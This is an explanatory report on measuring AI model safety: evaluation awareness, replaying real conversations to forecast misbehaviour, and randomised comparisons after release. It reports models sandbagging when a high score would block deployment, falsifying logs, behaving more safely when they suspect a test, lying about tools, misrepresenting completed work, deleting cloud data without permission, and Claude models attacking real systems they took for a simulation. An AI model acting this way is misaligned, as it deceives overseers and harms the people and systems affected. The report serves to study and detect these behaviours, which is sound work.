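The most direct evidence comes from editing a model's reasoning. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues studied models trained not to take covert actions, such as hiding information from the user. The models took covert actions less often when the researchers added reasoning about being in a test, and more often when they removed it. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites this result alongside later evidence that models that mention a test often behave more safely.

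Work on Claude Sonnet 4.5 supports the same conclusion. Anthropic suppressed internal features that had become more prominent during alignment training. In *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, the speaker reports that when features for fake or suspicious content were suppressed, the model said much less often that it was being tested, and its misaligned behaviour increased. Such features may also help a model notice harmful requests, so suppressing them could have changed more than its awareness of being tested.

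Garg, Mitra and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English*, changed the setting and left the model alone. They gave four open models the same requests in English and five Indian languages, with different notes in front:

| Note before the request | Change in refusals of harmful requests | Change in refusals of harmless requests |
|---|---|---|
| Replies are logged to improve the service | +2.5 points | +0.4 points |
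| Replies are logged and a safety team reviews them | +7.1 points | +1.8 points |
| This is a scored safety test | +13.8 points | +3.9 points |

The increase for harmful requests appeared in every model and language. The requests were identical, so differences in difficulty can't explain it. But benchmark prompts rarely include a note that the model is being tested, so the effect of their subtler cues is probably smaller. The notes may also have made the models more cautious by making the requests seem more consequential, even if the models didn't infer that they were being tested. In Nayan and colleagues' experiments, a note that a grader would assess the answer lowered compliance with harmful requests by 4.8 points on average, but a note that the situation was real lowered it by 5.8.

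Awareness of a test doesn't always make a model more cautious. In *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal*, Qwen3-32B complied with requests 24 to 46 points more often when its reasoning described a possible test of its ability to follow instructions than when it described a possible test of its limits. A safety score could therefore understate safety if the model treats the benchmark as a test of instruction-following. Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff (2026), cited by Garg and colleagues, conclude that stated awareness has only a limited effect on behaviour. The size and direction of the effect seem to depend on the model and the test, so a company can't apply a standard correction to a published score.

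### How awareness changes during training

Reinforcement learning can increase a model's awareness that it is being tested, which complicates comparisons between checkpoints. Schoen and Nitishinskaya followed o3 through part of its capability training, before any safety training, in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (OpenAI research blog, March 2026). The share of samples in which o3 stated that it was being tested rose from 2% to 20.6% on alignment tests, although the training included no such tests. That share stayed at zero on capability tests, but metagaming rose on both kinds of test.

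Metagaming also increased on a test where the length of the reasoning stayed about the same, so longer reasoning doesn't explain the rise. The model didn't reliably behave better as it reasoned more about oversight. On several alignment tests, misaligned actions stayed common or became more common. The model could correctly suspect that it was being tested but wrongly guess what the test rewarded, for example by concluding that it should obey every instruction.

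Later alignment training had mixed effects. On an impossible coding task, metagaming fell only from 62.1% to 58.3% between the end of capability training and the released o3. On a test where a high score would block the model's deployment, metagaming rose from 23.5% to 54.5%, and misaligned actions, here deliberate underperformance, rose from 1.7% to 10.8%. On a test that tempted the model to falsify a log, metagaming fell from 54.9% to 2.7% and misaligned actions fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. OpenAI could not yet tell whether this last result was a real improvement or the model had learned to stop writing such reasoning down. A drop in stated awareness is therefore weak evidence that a safety gain will carry over to behaviour with users.

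The two released Olmo checkpoints allow a rough estimate of how much stated awareness can matter. *Tracing eval awareness emergence through training of OLMo 3* (2026) reports tests of ten checkpoints between steps 50 and 2,300, using 444 prompts from five safety benchmarks and eight answers to each. Stated awareness rose about 1.5-fold on average. An earlier study by the company Goodfire and the UK's AI Security Institute found that it roughly doubled between the two released checkpoints. In that study, about 3–6% of answers stated awareness, and the model refused harmful requests 3 to 18 percentage points more often in those answers than in the rest.

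At the top of that range, a rise in stated awareness from 3% to 6% of answers would add only about half a point to the refusal rate (0.03 × 18). Awareness is more common on benchmarks of bare harmful requests, but even a rise from 15% to 30% would add less than three points. Olmo's safety average rose by 15 points, so stated awareness probably accounts for only a small part of the gain. These figures don't rule out a larger effect from silent recognition.

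### Mistaking real systems for a test

A model can also mistake a real situation for a test. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic examined four incidents in which Claude models entered outside organisations' systems during security exercises. The instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the models connected to the real internet.

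The evidence is most detailed for Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic showed separate copies of the model each piece of output from the incident on its own, and the copies classified 79% of the pieces as coming from real systems. During the incident, the model's reasoning clearly recognised signs of a real system for only about 1% of its actions. It described the output as part of the simulation for 72%, and did not address whether it was real for the rest. The model could therefore recognise the evidence in isolation, but during the incident, what it had already read and done led it to a different conclusion.

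A mistaken belief doesn't fully explain the behaviour. Anthropic replayed the moment before a harmful step with stronger signs that the systems were real. The model acknowledged that they might be real in about 88% of replays, up from about 11%, but it took the step about as often as before. It abandoned its original plan every time only when the output stated outright that the target was on the public internet. Anthropic at first accepted the model's stated belief that it was in a simulation, but now attributes the behaviour to biased reasoning and recklessness.

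In the formula, a is higher than b for such exercises because an attack seems harmless in a simulation. The danger comes from a high r outside tests. Anthropic did not anticipate this in its checks before release, none of which combined mixed signs of simulation and reality with a task that had no permitted solution. In a later replica of the scenario, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time and two newer models about 30%. The newer models did so only after stating that the setting was simulated, which was true in the replica, so the lower figure doesn't show how they would behave with real systems.

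Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody instructs the model to carry out an attack. A customer service assistant with access to accounts could still show a milder version, for example by mistaking a real order from a customer named "Test" for dummy data and deleting it.

### Comparing test items with real conversations

The company can start by giving one detector a few hundred benchmark transcripts and as many of its own customers' conversations, mixed together and unlabelled. The detector's instructions must be the same for both, because a detector that labels almost everything a test would flag most of the benchmark whether or not it was recognisable. If it flags 95% of the benchmark and 6% of the conversations, the benchmark is easy to recognise, but if it also flags 80% of the conversations, the detector is flagging too much. Each checkpoint should also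 serve as the detector, since the later one may have become better at recognising tests. Where the model's reasoning is available, the company can also count stated awareness and metagaming in both sets.

A high detection rate may reflect only the format of the prompts. When Nayan and colleagues varied format and purpose independently, Gemma 2 9B's detection score fell from 0.676 to 0.508, where 0.5 is chance. The model had mostly been labelling anything in a benchmark format as a test. The set of real conversations should therefore include some that look like exams, such as a customer's numbered list of questions.

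The next step is to compare behaviour on recognised and unrecognised items, but a simple comparison is misleading because the two groups contain different kinds of request. Blunt harmful requests are easy to recognise as tests and also easy to refuse, while realistic ones with plenty of context are harder on both counts. Here is an invented model whose refusals don't depend on recognition at all:

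| Kind of item | Items | Recognised as tests | Refused, whether recognised or not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blunt | 100 | 80 | 95% |
| Realistic | 100 | 20 | 70% |

It refuses 90% of the recognised items and 75% of the unrecognised ones. The 15-point gap comes entirely from the mix of items.

The Olmo analysis reduces this problem by comparing answers to the same prompt. Each prompt has eight answers, and for some prompts only some of the answers mention a test. On these prompts, the model refused somewhat more often in answers that mentioned a test. This gap tended to grow during reinforcement learning, though it varied a lot between checkpoints. The comparison still doesn't prove that awareness caused the refusals, because dwelling on how suspicious a request looks may lead the model both to mention a test and to refuse.

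Changing the test cues gives stronger evidence. The company can rewrite benchmark items in its customers' style without changing the substance of the requests, then run both versions on both checkpoints. Telling the models in a system prompt that the deployment is real is not a substitute. In *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026), such prompts did not convince models that they were talking to real users, while text in the style of AI researchers made models 13% to 27% more likely to say they were being evaluated.

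Rewriting may make some requests harder to judge, but it should affect both checkpoints similarly, so the change between checkpoints is more informative than the unsafe rate at either one. If the unsafe rate falls from 10% to 4% on the original items but only from 12% to 11% on the rewritten ones, most of the gain depends on the benchmark's wording, and the company should expect an improvement closer to one percentage point when customers make such requests.

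## Replaying real conversations with the new model before release

A developer can test a new model on real requests instead of rewriting benchmark items to look like them. In deployment simulation, the new model answers conversation prefixes, which are real conversations with an earlier model cut off just after a user's message. The share of bad replies is then a direct forecast of the rate in production. Williams and colleagues tested the method on the same GPT-5 releases as the Challenging Prompts. GPT-5.2 classified 5.1% of replayed conversations as tests, about the same share as for real ones, so test recognition should distort the results little.

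### The procedure

1. Sample prefixes. The developer picks user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model and keeps each conversation up to that message. Each kind of request is then about as common in the sample as in use.
2. Regenerate the next reply. The new model answers every prefix in conditions as close to production as possible.
3. Audit the replies for new failures. An automated search looks for kinds of misbehaviour that the developer does not yet track.
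4. Freeze the graders and forecasts. Each kind of misbehaviour, old or new, gets a fixed grading prompt for the judge model, and the share of replies it flags becomes the forecast.
5. Remeasure after release. The same graders label replies from real conversations with the new model, and the developer reports how far off the forecasts were.

The last step is to check whether the audit missed an important new failure, whether each rate moved in the forecast direction, and how close the forecast rates were to the observed ones. Unless the graders stay the same throughout, a difference between forecast and outcome could come from a change in grading.

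Each replay covers a single reply. In early experiments, simulating several turns did not noticeably improve the estimates.

To forecast whether a behavior would become more or less common, the researchers had the old and new models answer the same prefixes and compared the two replayed rates. Any bias that affects both replays by the same factor cancels in this comparison. On prefixes from GPT-5.2's period, GPT-5.2 gave 14.3 hateful replies per 100,000 and GPT-5.4 gave 25.1, so the researchers forecast a rise. The production rate did rise, from 17.8 to 39.0.

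### Forecasts of direction

Replay correctly predicted whether the production rate would rise or fall in 20 of the 27 comparisons for disallowed content, against 16 for the Challenging Prompts. Random guessing would get 20 or more right about 1% of the time, though the comparisons are not fully independent. Where the production rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, replay was right in 12 of 13 cases. The one miss was sexual content from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2, where the conversations themselves seem to have changed.

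Before release, a developer knows the size of the forecast change but not which rates will actually change by a factor of 1.5. In the published figures, the two replayed rates differ by a factor of at least 1.5 in 12 of the 27 comparisons, and the forecast direction was right in ten of those. It was also right in ten of the other 15, where the forecast change was smaller. A large forecast change is therefore fairly good evidence of the direction, and a small one is weak evidence.

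### Scoring a forecast rate

To compare forecast rates, Williams and colleagues used the binomial negative log-likelihood. If the forecast is a probability p and K of N replies turn out to be bad, then

loss = −(K × log p + (N − K) × log(1 − p)).

Apart from a constant, this is the negative logarithm of how probable the observed count would be if the forecast were correct. A lower loss is better, and on average the true rate gets the lowest loss. Suppose 10 of 100,000 replies are bad:

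| Forecast per 100,000 replies | Loss |
|---|---|
| 1 | 116.1 |
| 5 | 104.0 |
| 10 | 102.1 |
| 20 | 105.2 |
| 100 | 169.1 |

The difference of 1.9 between the forecasts of 5 and 10 means that the observed count is about seven times as probable under the forecast of 10. A forecast ten times too high loses more points than one ten times too low. The same proportional error also loses more points when the behaviour is common. If 100 replies were bad instead of 10, a forecast of half the true rate would lose about 19 points instead of 1.9.

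### Forecast rates against a forecast of no change

Across 60 combinations of behaviour and release, the forecast and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. The median error was a factor of 1.5, according to OpenAI's summary of the study. But any sensible forecast would correlate with the actual rates, because some behaviours are always far more common than others. For GPT-5.4's 20 behaviours, the published rates give a correlation of 0.88 for replay and 0.87 for assuming that GPT-5.2's rates would continue. The median error is a factor of about 1.5 for both.

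The nine behaviours that are not disallowed content show both how useful replay can be and how badly it can fail. All rates are per 100,000 turns:

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2's rate, unchanged | Replay forecast | GPT-5.4's actual rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Stating that it is being tested | 10.3 | 2.7 | 2.2 |
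| Claiming to work in the background | 16.0 | 12.1 | 8.3 |
| Misrepresenting completed work | 256.0 | 281.2 | 259.1 |
| Claiming real-world experiences | 49.0 | 15.4 | 34.5 |
| Concealing uncertainty | 244.0 | 339.0 | 246.8 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |
| Fabricating facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |

The rate of lying about tools more than tripled, and the replay forecast was within 5% of the new rate. A developer who saw that forecast could have looked into the problem before release. But for fabricated facts, the old rate was a much better predictor than replay.

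Replay had a lower loss than the no-change forecast for 11 of the 20 behaviours, but its average loss was slightly higher (p = 0.66 in a test of whether replay was better). Three behaviours largely determine this result. Per 100,000 replies, replay was about 100 points worse than the no-change forecast on fabricated facts and 57 worse on calculator hacking, but 97 better on lying about tools. Over all 20 behaviours, it was 65 points worse.

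Replay had a smaller error than a no-change forecast for eight of the 11 behaviours whose actual rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but for only three of the nine whose rate changed less. This split favours replay, because a no-change forecast is always off by at least a factor of 1.5 in the first group. Still, developers most need a warning when a rate is about to change a lot, and a no-change forecast can never give one.

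### How the forecasts changed

Williams and colleagues publicly registered their GPT-5.4 forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the model's release. They then made the replay more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April, after the release but one day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. They therefore could not have fitted the new forecasts to the results.

After seeing the outcomes, they corrected the calculation behind the Challenging Prompts forecasts and a copying error in the no-change forecast, which had listed GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 instead of 267.7. The table gives the probability of an advantage for replay at least as large as the observed one if neither method were better:

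| Version | Against no change | Against Challenging Prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 6 March, before release | 0.64 | 0.13 |
| 20 April, outcomes not yet seen | 0.20 | 0.006 |
| Corrected after outcomes were seen | 0.66 | 0.047 |

The copying error, a single common behaviour, accounts for the whole change from 0.20 to 0.66 in the first column.

The figure of 0.047 comes from comparing the two methods on nine kinds of disallowed content. Replay had the lower loss on six of them. If neither method were better, each of the nine differences in loss would be equally likely to favour either one. The test therefore tries all 512 combinations of signs for these differences and counts how many give an average that favours replay at least as strongly as the actual average. There were 24, or 4.7%. Because the researchers corrected the inputs after seeing the outcomes, they do not treat this as confirmation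 of their hypothesis. The forecasts made before the release also favoured replay, but not by enough to rule out chance.

### Calculator hacking

Calculator hacking, in which a model does a calculation in the browser and passes it off as a search, first appeared in GPT-5.1, and OpenAI had not tracked it before. GPT-5.1 also did this when it answered prefixes from GPT-5's conversations, although GPT-5 had not. Williams and colleagues conclude that their audit would have caught the behaviour before release. The Challenging Prompts were built from old failures, so they were very unlikely to have caught it.

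This is encouraging but limited evidence for the audit. The researchers ran it after they knew about the problem, and calculator hacking was the most common misaligned behaviour in GPT-5.1, so it was relatively easy to find. It was also the only new misalignment they knew of in ChatGPT during these releases. They found no other when they searched real GPT-5.4 conversations, so they could not use that release to test whether the audit would catch one.

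Replaying conversations can reveal a behaviour without accurately predicting how often it will occur. For GPT-5.4, the forecast for calculator hacking was 1.7 per 100,000 turns, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast. The forecast implied a fall of about 85% from GPT-5.2's rate of 11.0, but the rate roughly tripled.

### Unrealistic replay and changed prefixes

A forecast can fail because the replay differs from the real product, for example in how the tools respond. It can also fail because people have different conversations with the new model than they had with the old one. To separate these errors, Williams and colleagues also had GPT-5.4 answer prefixes from its own period, which became available after release. Then

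forecast ÷ actual rate = (replay on old prefixes ÷ replay on own prefixes) × (replay on own prefixes ÷ actual rate).

The first factor on the right measures the effect of changed prefixes, the second measures how unrealistic the replay was, and the two can partly cancel each other.

For GPT-5.4, unrealistic replay caused the largest errors. With a perfectly realistic replay, the worst remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. Changed prefixes can therefore explain at most a factor of 2.5 in the 21-fold error for calculator hacking, which leaves a factor of at least eight for the replay. The researchers suspect the main cause was generating the replies with different software from the live product's, a problem they have since fixed. Removing personal details from conversations can also distort the results. In its system card for GPT-5.5, OpenAI suspects that this step leads the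 judge model to wrongly flag replies for fabricated facts.

Changed prefixes mattered more for GPT-5.2. The published rates allow the same split for its nine kinds of disallowed content, and changed prefixes caused the larger error in seven of them. Here are five of the nine, per 100,000 turns:

| Type of content | Replay on GPT-5.1's prefixes (the forecast) | Replay on GPT-5.2's own prefixes | GPT-5.2's actual rate |
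|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 1.3 | 6.2 | 5.0 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 6.2 | 26.2 | 24.9 |
| Sexual content | 37.8 | 100.3 | 88.7 |
| Hate | 27.6 | 14.3 | 17.8 |
| Harassment | 29.2 | 37.6 | 56.0 |

For violent wrongdoing, the replay was realistic to within 5%, but the forecast was four times too low because the conversations had changed. Some of these differences are partly due to chance, since a rate of 1.3 per 100,000 is only two or three replies in a sample of 200,000. But a more realistic replay would not have corrected most of these forecasts.

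Prefixes matter partly because they contain the older model's replies. *Old Habits Die Hard* (2026) tested whether models repeat behaviour from earlier in a conversation. With the question held fixed, a Llama 3.1 model tended to repeat what it had done in its previous answer. The effect was stronger for refusals and flattery than for invented facts. If the old model refused early in a conversation, the new one may therefore refuse too, which would make the two models look more alike in a replay than they would in use.

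In a related experiment, *What If LLMs Ate Their Words* replayed recorded user messages but replaced the assistant's earlier replies with short neutral ones. The replacement changed how the conversations turned out, but the direction and size of the change varied widely between models and tasks. A developer therefore can't apply a standard correction for the older model's replies.

Using newer conversation prefixes may make the predictions more accurate, because misbehaviour rates vary a lot while a single model is in use. Williams and colleagues sampled prefixes from long periods but now think the most recent weeks might have given better forecasts.

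### Simulating tools

Replay is hardest for agents. A coding agent may read files, run commands and contact other systems hundreds of times in one task. The developer can rarely restore all those systems to their earlier state, and giving an unreleased model access to the live ones could cause the harm the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues therefore had a second language model simulate the tools' responses.

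They tried this on about 120,000 coding tasks that OpenAI employees had given to Codex, the company's coding agent. The simulating model got four aids:

- The original conversation, so that it could return the same result when the new model made the same tool call, including temporary faults.
- A copy of the code as it stood at the time, in which it could actually run commands.
- A searchable collection of past tool calls and responses.
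- Read-only access to network services.

GPT-5.4 judged realism by comparing the real ending of each task with a simulated one and choosing which was real. It picked the simulated ending 11.6% of the time without the four aids and 49.5% of the time with all of them, close to the 50% expected from random guessing.

This result shows only that GPT-5.4 could not tell the difference, and a stronger judge might. Endings that look real could also contain too much or too little misbehaviour. The researchers checked this by having GPT-5.4 redo its own tasks. OpenAI reports that the rates of misbehaviour in the repeated tasks were only just within the margin of error of the real ones.

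In July 2026, OpenAI replayed internal coding tasks with GPT-5.6 Sol and forecast more serious misaligned actions than with GPT-5.5, such as deleting cloud data without permission. OpenAI then monitored the model's real use inside the company and found an increase of similar size. This is the best sign so far that replay can work for agents, though it covers only use by OpenAI's own staff. The simulation had also become easier to spot, with the judge, now GPT-5.6 Sol, picking the simulated ending 42% of the time.

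In September, OpenAI replayed 54,218 internal tasks with both GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra. A monitor flagged serious misaligned actions in 73 tasks with Sol and 34 with Astra. That gap is too large to be chance, but the true gap may be smaller for two reasons. First, Astra may have behaved better because it suspected a test. Its reasoning mentioned being tested in 9.6% of the replays, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original traffic, which came from several models. The gap did not shrink when every task in which either model mentioned a test was left out, but this doesn't rule out suspicions the models didn't mention. Second, the monitor may have missed some of Astra's serious actions, because it relied on the models' written reasoning, and OpenAI found that Astra's reasoning reveals misbehaviour less often than earlier models' did.

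### Forecasts in later system cards

OpenAI has also replayed ChatGPT conversations for later releases, and its forecasts sometimes differ from the benchmark results for the same model. For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI forecast from replay that disallowed sexual content would rise 40% compared with GPT-5.5, but the failure rate on the Challenging Prompts fell from 5.6% to 5.2%. The benchmark failure rate for gore rose from 20.0% to 29.2%, but replay showed no significant change. OpenAI counted a change as significant if chance would produce one that large less than 10% of the time. It did not correct for testing many behaviours, so with 20 behaviours, about two would pass by chance alone.

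For this release, OpenAI compared one replay with another so that errors common to both would cancel. It also checked the replay method by having GPT-5.5 answer prefixes from its own conversations. The replayed rates differed from GPT-5.5's real rates by a median factor of 1.2 for disallowed content and 1.5 for misaligned behaviour.

The fifth step of the procedure has proved hard to keep up. OpenAI published forecasts for GPT-5.5 in April, but by July it had changed its software too much to compare them fairly with the real rates. The April forecast for harassment by GPT-5.5 was about 56 per 100,000 turns, and the July forecast for GPT-5.6 Sol was 8.6. OpenAI found no significant difference in harassment between the two models, so most of that gap must come from changes in the measurement. A developer can check a forecast only if it keeps the old version of the measurement running until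 the results are in.

### Replaying public conversations

Outsiders do not have OpenAI's conversations, but they can use WildChat, a public collection of about a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. Volunteers had free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and agreed to share their chats. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) describes how to use the collection. An evaluator takes a random sample of conversations, removes the last reply from each, has the model under test write a new one, and grades the new replies with a judge model. The sample should not favour difficult prompts, because the aim is to estimate how often failures occur.

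OpenAI could check this method against its own production rates. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 public WildChat conversations with each of GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. The WildChat forecasts were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private conversations. The WildChat forecasts correctly predicted which of two models would do better on a given behaviour 63.9% of the time, which is clearly better than chance. An outsider could use such a forecast to tell a rare failure from a common one, but not to choose between two similar checkpoints.

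Sheahan and Carroll also included o3 and GPT-5. Across the five models, 95% of the forecasts were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. Replaying WildChat conversations reproduced calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 at about the real rate, although the conversations are older than the behaviour.

Errors were much larger for the six behaviours most closely linked to agents' work, such as lying about tools and misrepresenting completed work. Sheahan and Carroll put them at about 37 times those for other behaviours. This is hard to reconcile with their average error of 3.6 for all misaligned behaviours, so the ratio is better read as a rough indication than as an exact figure. The errors were larger because the sampled conversations contain little of the long work with tools in which such failures arise. About two-thirds had at most two user messages, and 3% consisted only of a greeting.

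Outsiders usually can't see a model's full reasoning either. When the judge model didn't see it, the average error for misaligned behaviours rose only from 3.6 to 4.0. But the error for concealed uncertainty roughly tripled, probably because a confident answer looks the same whether or not the reasoning showed uncertainty.

### Agreement with Petri

Sheahan and Carroll also compared models from different developers. They had 15 models from four companies each answer 10,000 WildChat prompts, and GPT-5.4 flagged every reply containing anything it classed as misaligned. Eleven of these models also had published scores from Petri, Anthropic's tool for auditing models in invented conversations designed to provoke serious misconduct such as deception or resisting oversight. The rankings from the two methods had a correlation of 0.973 and agreed on the order of 53 of the 55 pairs of models.

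This is surprising, because WildChat consists mostly of short everyday chats. One explanation is that the same general tendency shapes how a model behaves in ordinary conversations and when the stakes are high. If so, developers could learn a good deal about rare and serious risks from an easily run test on public chats.

The other explanation is that Petri's overall score depends largely on ordinary faults, such as invented facts or poorly judged refusals, which also occur in WildChat. The agreement would then show that both methods measure general quality, and neither ranking would be much evidence about serious misconduct. Sheahan and Carroll do not know which explanation is right. A comparison using only Petri's most serious categories would help to decide, because any agreement that came from ordinary faults should weaken when those are excluded.

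Either way, the result has limited use for choosing between two checkpoints. Scores on both tests have improved over time, and that alone would put old and new models in a similar order on both. The judge may also favour other OpenAI models, which follow similar policies. Replacing the judge with o3 hardly changed the order, but o3 is also an OpenAI model.

### How many conversations a rare failure needs

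If a failure occurs with probability p in each reply, the chance of seeing it at least once in N replies is

1 − (1 − p)^N, or about 1 − e^(−N × p) when p is small.

If a failure occurs in 0.003% of replies, replaying 100,000 conversations would produce 3 failures on average, and the chance of seeing at least one is 95%. If the failure never appears in 100,000 replies, its true rate is probably below 0.003%, which could still mean up to 30 failures per million replies.

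A single example may not be enough to identify a new kind of failure, so Williams and colleagues assumed that their audit would detect any kind that appeared at least ten times. To keep the chance of missing any of up to ten new kinds to at most 5%, they needed each kind to have a 99.5% chance of appearing that often, which requires an expected count of about 20. A failure would reach that count at a rate of 0.00286% in GPT-5.4's 700,000 conversations, but would need a rate of 0.02% in a sample of 100,000.

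Detecting a change takes even more data. Suppose a failure rises from 5 to 7.5 per 100,000 replies between two checkpoints. With 100,000 replies from each, the expected counts are 5 and 7.5, a difference that chance can easily hide. The expected difference reaches two standard errors only with about 800,000 replies from each checkpoint. OpenAI says its experiments could not be expected to measure behaviour rarer than one in 200,000 messages.

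Random sampling is impractical for very rare harms. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a replay of one million. Williams and colleagues suggest sampling risky conversations more heavily and then correcting for it. If 1% of conversations are risky and all the failures occur among them, replaying 100,000 risky ones reveals as many failures as replaying ten million ordinary ones. The developer then multiplies the measured rate by 0.01 to estimate the rate across all conversations. The method works only if the developer can identify the risky conversations in advance, so tests designed to provoke failures remain necessary.

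### What replay misses

A replay ends with the new model's reply, so it can't show what the user would have written next. A warmer model might lead people to confide in it more, and a more capable one might attract harder or more dangerous requests. GPT-5.4's rate of replies that encourage emotional dependence was 32.1 per 100,000, about three times the forecast of 10.6. Dependence may build up over many turns with the same model, which would make it hard to forecast from single replies. The published figures do not show why the forecast was too low.

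Old conversations also contain no requests that depend on new features. If a release lets the assistant make purchases, replaying earlier conversations can't measure how often it buys the wrong thing. Williams and colleagues warn that their results do not show that replay would still work after such a large change in what a model can do.

Replay can also overstate what users will encounter. The forecasts in the GPT-5.5 card cover the model without the filters and other safeguards around it, and OpenAI expected lower rates in the real product.

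### Replaying a company's own conversations

The company with the customer service system has an advantage over other outsiders because it has its own conversations. It can take a few thousand recent prefixes, remove personal details, and have the current and new checkpoints answer them with its own system prompt. The tools must be simulated so that a replayed conversation doesn't issue a second refund. The company should also compare the current checkpoint's replay results with its real failure rate. If the two are far apart, the forecast for the new checkpoint will probably be wrong too.

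The same replies can show whether the new model follows customers' instructions better. The company could measure how often each checkpoint meets the demands in real requests and how useful its answers are, since OpenAI describes replay as suitable for any property of a model's behaviour. Missed demands are far more common than unsafe answers, so a small sample is enough. With 2,000 prefixes, a fall in missed demands from 10% to 8% is slightly more than two standard errors. But the GPT-5 study did not test forecasts of instruction following, so the company should write down its forecast before switching and check it against real conversations afterwards.

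## Measuring behaviour after release

A company that wrote down a forecast before switching checkpoints can check it once customers are using the new one. The obvious method is to compare the rate of bad replies in the month before the switch with the rate in the month after. But that comparison mixes two effects:

observed change = (new checkpoint after − old checkpoint after) + (old checkpoint after − old checkpoint before).

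The first bracket is the effect of the new checkpoint, and the second is the change that would have happened without it. Suppose the old checkpoint gave 60 bad replies per 100,000 turns in March and the new one gives 66 in April. If April's requests were riskier, so that the old checkpoint would have given 80, then the new one prevented 14 bad replies per 100,000 turns even though the rate rose by six. If every customer switched on the same day, nobody can observe that rate of 80.

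### What else changes with the model

Factors other than the model can easily account for most of the change in measured behaviour. In the GPT-5 study by Williams and colleagues, the median variation within one release exceeded the median change between releases. Some of that variation is probably sampling noise, because rare behaviours occur only a few times in a single week, but OpenAI also updated the system prompt and made other adjustments while the models were in use.

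Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes such adjustments. In March and April 2026, users complained that Claude Code, the company's coding agent, had become worse. Anthropic traced the complaints to three changes, none of them to the models. It had lowered the default amount of reasoning, introduced a bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning in some sessions, and instructed the model in the system prompt to keep final responses to 100 words or fewer unless the task needed more.

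Anthropic shipped the instruction on 16 April together with a new model, Opus 4.7. A customer who compared coding quality before and after that date would have attributed the combined effect to the model. Anthropic had tested the instruction internally for several weeks and found no harm. It found a 3% drop on one evaluation, for both Opus 4.7 and its predecessor, only when it removed lines of the prompt one at a time and used a broader set of evaluations.

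### Assigning users at random

The better design keeps both checkpoints in use over the same weeks and assigns each user to one at random. Both groups then bring similar requests and are exposed to the same news, holidays and filter updates, so the old checkpoint's group supplies the missing 80. One frozen scorer labels a random sample of replies from both groups, with no information about which checkpoint produced them. The scorer can still make errors, so the company has to check that they are similar for both checkpoints.

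Assigning users to models is simple to automate. In *Aligning Large Language Models with Searcher Preferences* (2026), the social platform RedNote tested a further-trained model against the version it was serving. It hashed each user ID into an arbitrary-looking number and sorted users into groups by the remainder after division. Each group got 10% of live traffic. The same user always lands in the same group, so the model doesn't change halfway through a conversation. Because earlier replies influence later ones, such a change would blur the difference between the models.

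Both groups should also have the same system prompt. If the developer has tuned a new prompt for the new checkpoint, the experiment measures the combined effect of the two changes. That is the right comparison for deciding whether to adopt both together, but separating their effects requires a third group with the new checkpoint and the old prompt.

*Identifying Model Quality Effects on User Engagement* (2026) reports that business platforms often cannot keep a control group on an old model, because of maintenance costs and the inconvenience of giving users different products. They then use before-and-after data instead. Randomly assigning users to the old or new model for a few weeks during the switch avoids much of this problem, but it can't show slow effects such as growing emotional dependence.

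### How many turns a comparison needs

The number of turns needed in each group depends on the two rates, p₁ and p₂:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / (p₁ − p₂)².

The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%, so two identical checkpoints would appear to differ in one experiment out of 20. The 0.84 sets the power at 80%, so the experiment would detect a real difference of the stated size four times out of five. Halving the difference between the rates roughly quadruples the number of turns needed, because the formula divides by the square of that difference.

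| Change per 100,000 turns | Turns needed in each group |
|---|---|
| 10,000 to 8,000 | 3,200 |
| 60 to 30 | 78,000 |
| 60 to 40 | 196,000 |
| 60 to 50 | 860,000 |
| 5 to 6.25 | 5.7 million |

The first row could be customers' demands that the model misses, which a small company can measure in a few weeks. Only the largest products can measure the last row, which is close to the self-harm rates in the GPT-5 data. OpenAI's samples of about 200,000 conversations for each of its three earlier models would be just large enough to detect a fall from 60 to 40.

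Testing many behaviours requires an even larger sample. Correcting for 20 behaviours by dividing the 5% significance threshold by 20 nearly doubles the sample needed to detect a fall from 60 to 50, to about 1.6 million turns per group.

#### Repeated turns from one user

The formula assumes that every turn is independent, but turns from the same user tend to resemble each other. With 860,000 turns per group, the expected counts are 516 and 430 bad replies, a difference of 86. A single persistent user who elicits 40 bad replies can create or hide almost half of that difference, depending on which group they are randomly assigned to.

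Technical faults can cluster in the same way. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes a routing error in August 2025 that sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to the wrong servers, up to 16% of them in the worst hour. A user whose request went to a wrong server was likely to have the next one sent there too, so some users got far more bad replies than the average suggests.

The correction for overlapping benchmarks applies here too. If each user contributes m turns with correlation ρ, the required sample grows by a factor of about

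1 + (m − 1) × ρ.

With ten turns per user and a correlation of 0.05, the factor is 1.45, which raises the required number of turns from 860,000 to about 1.25 million. The factor is larger if a few users contribute most of the turns. An analyst can allow for this by resampling whole users instead of single turns when calculating the margin of error.

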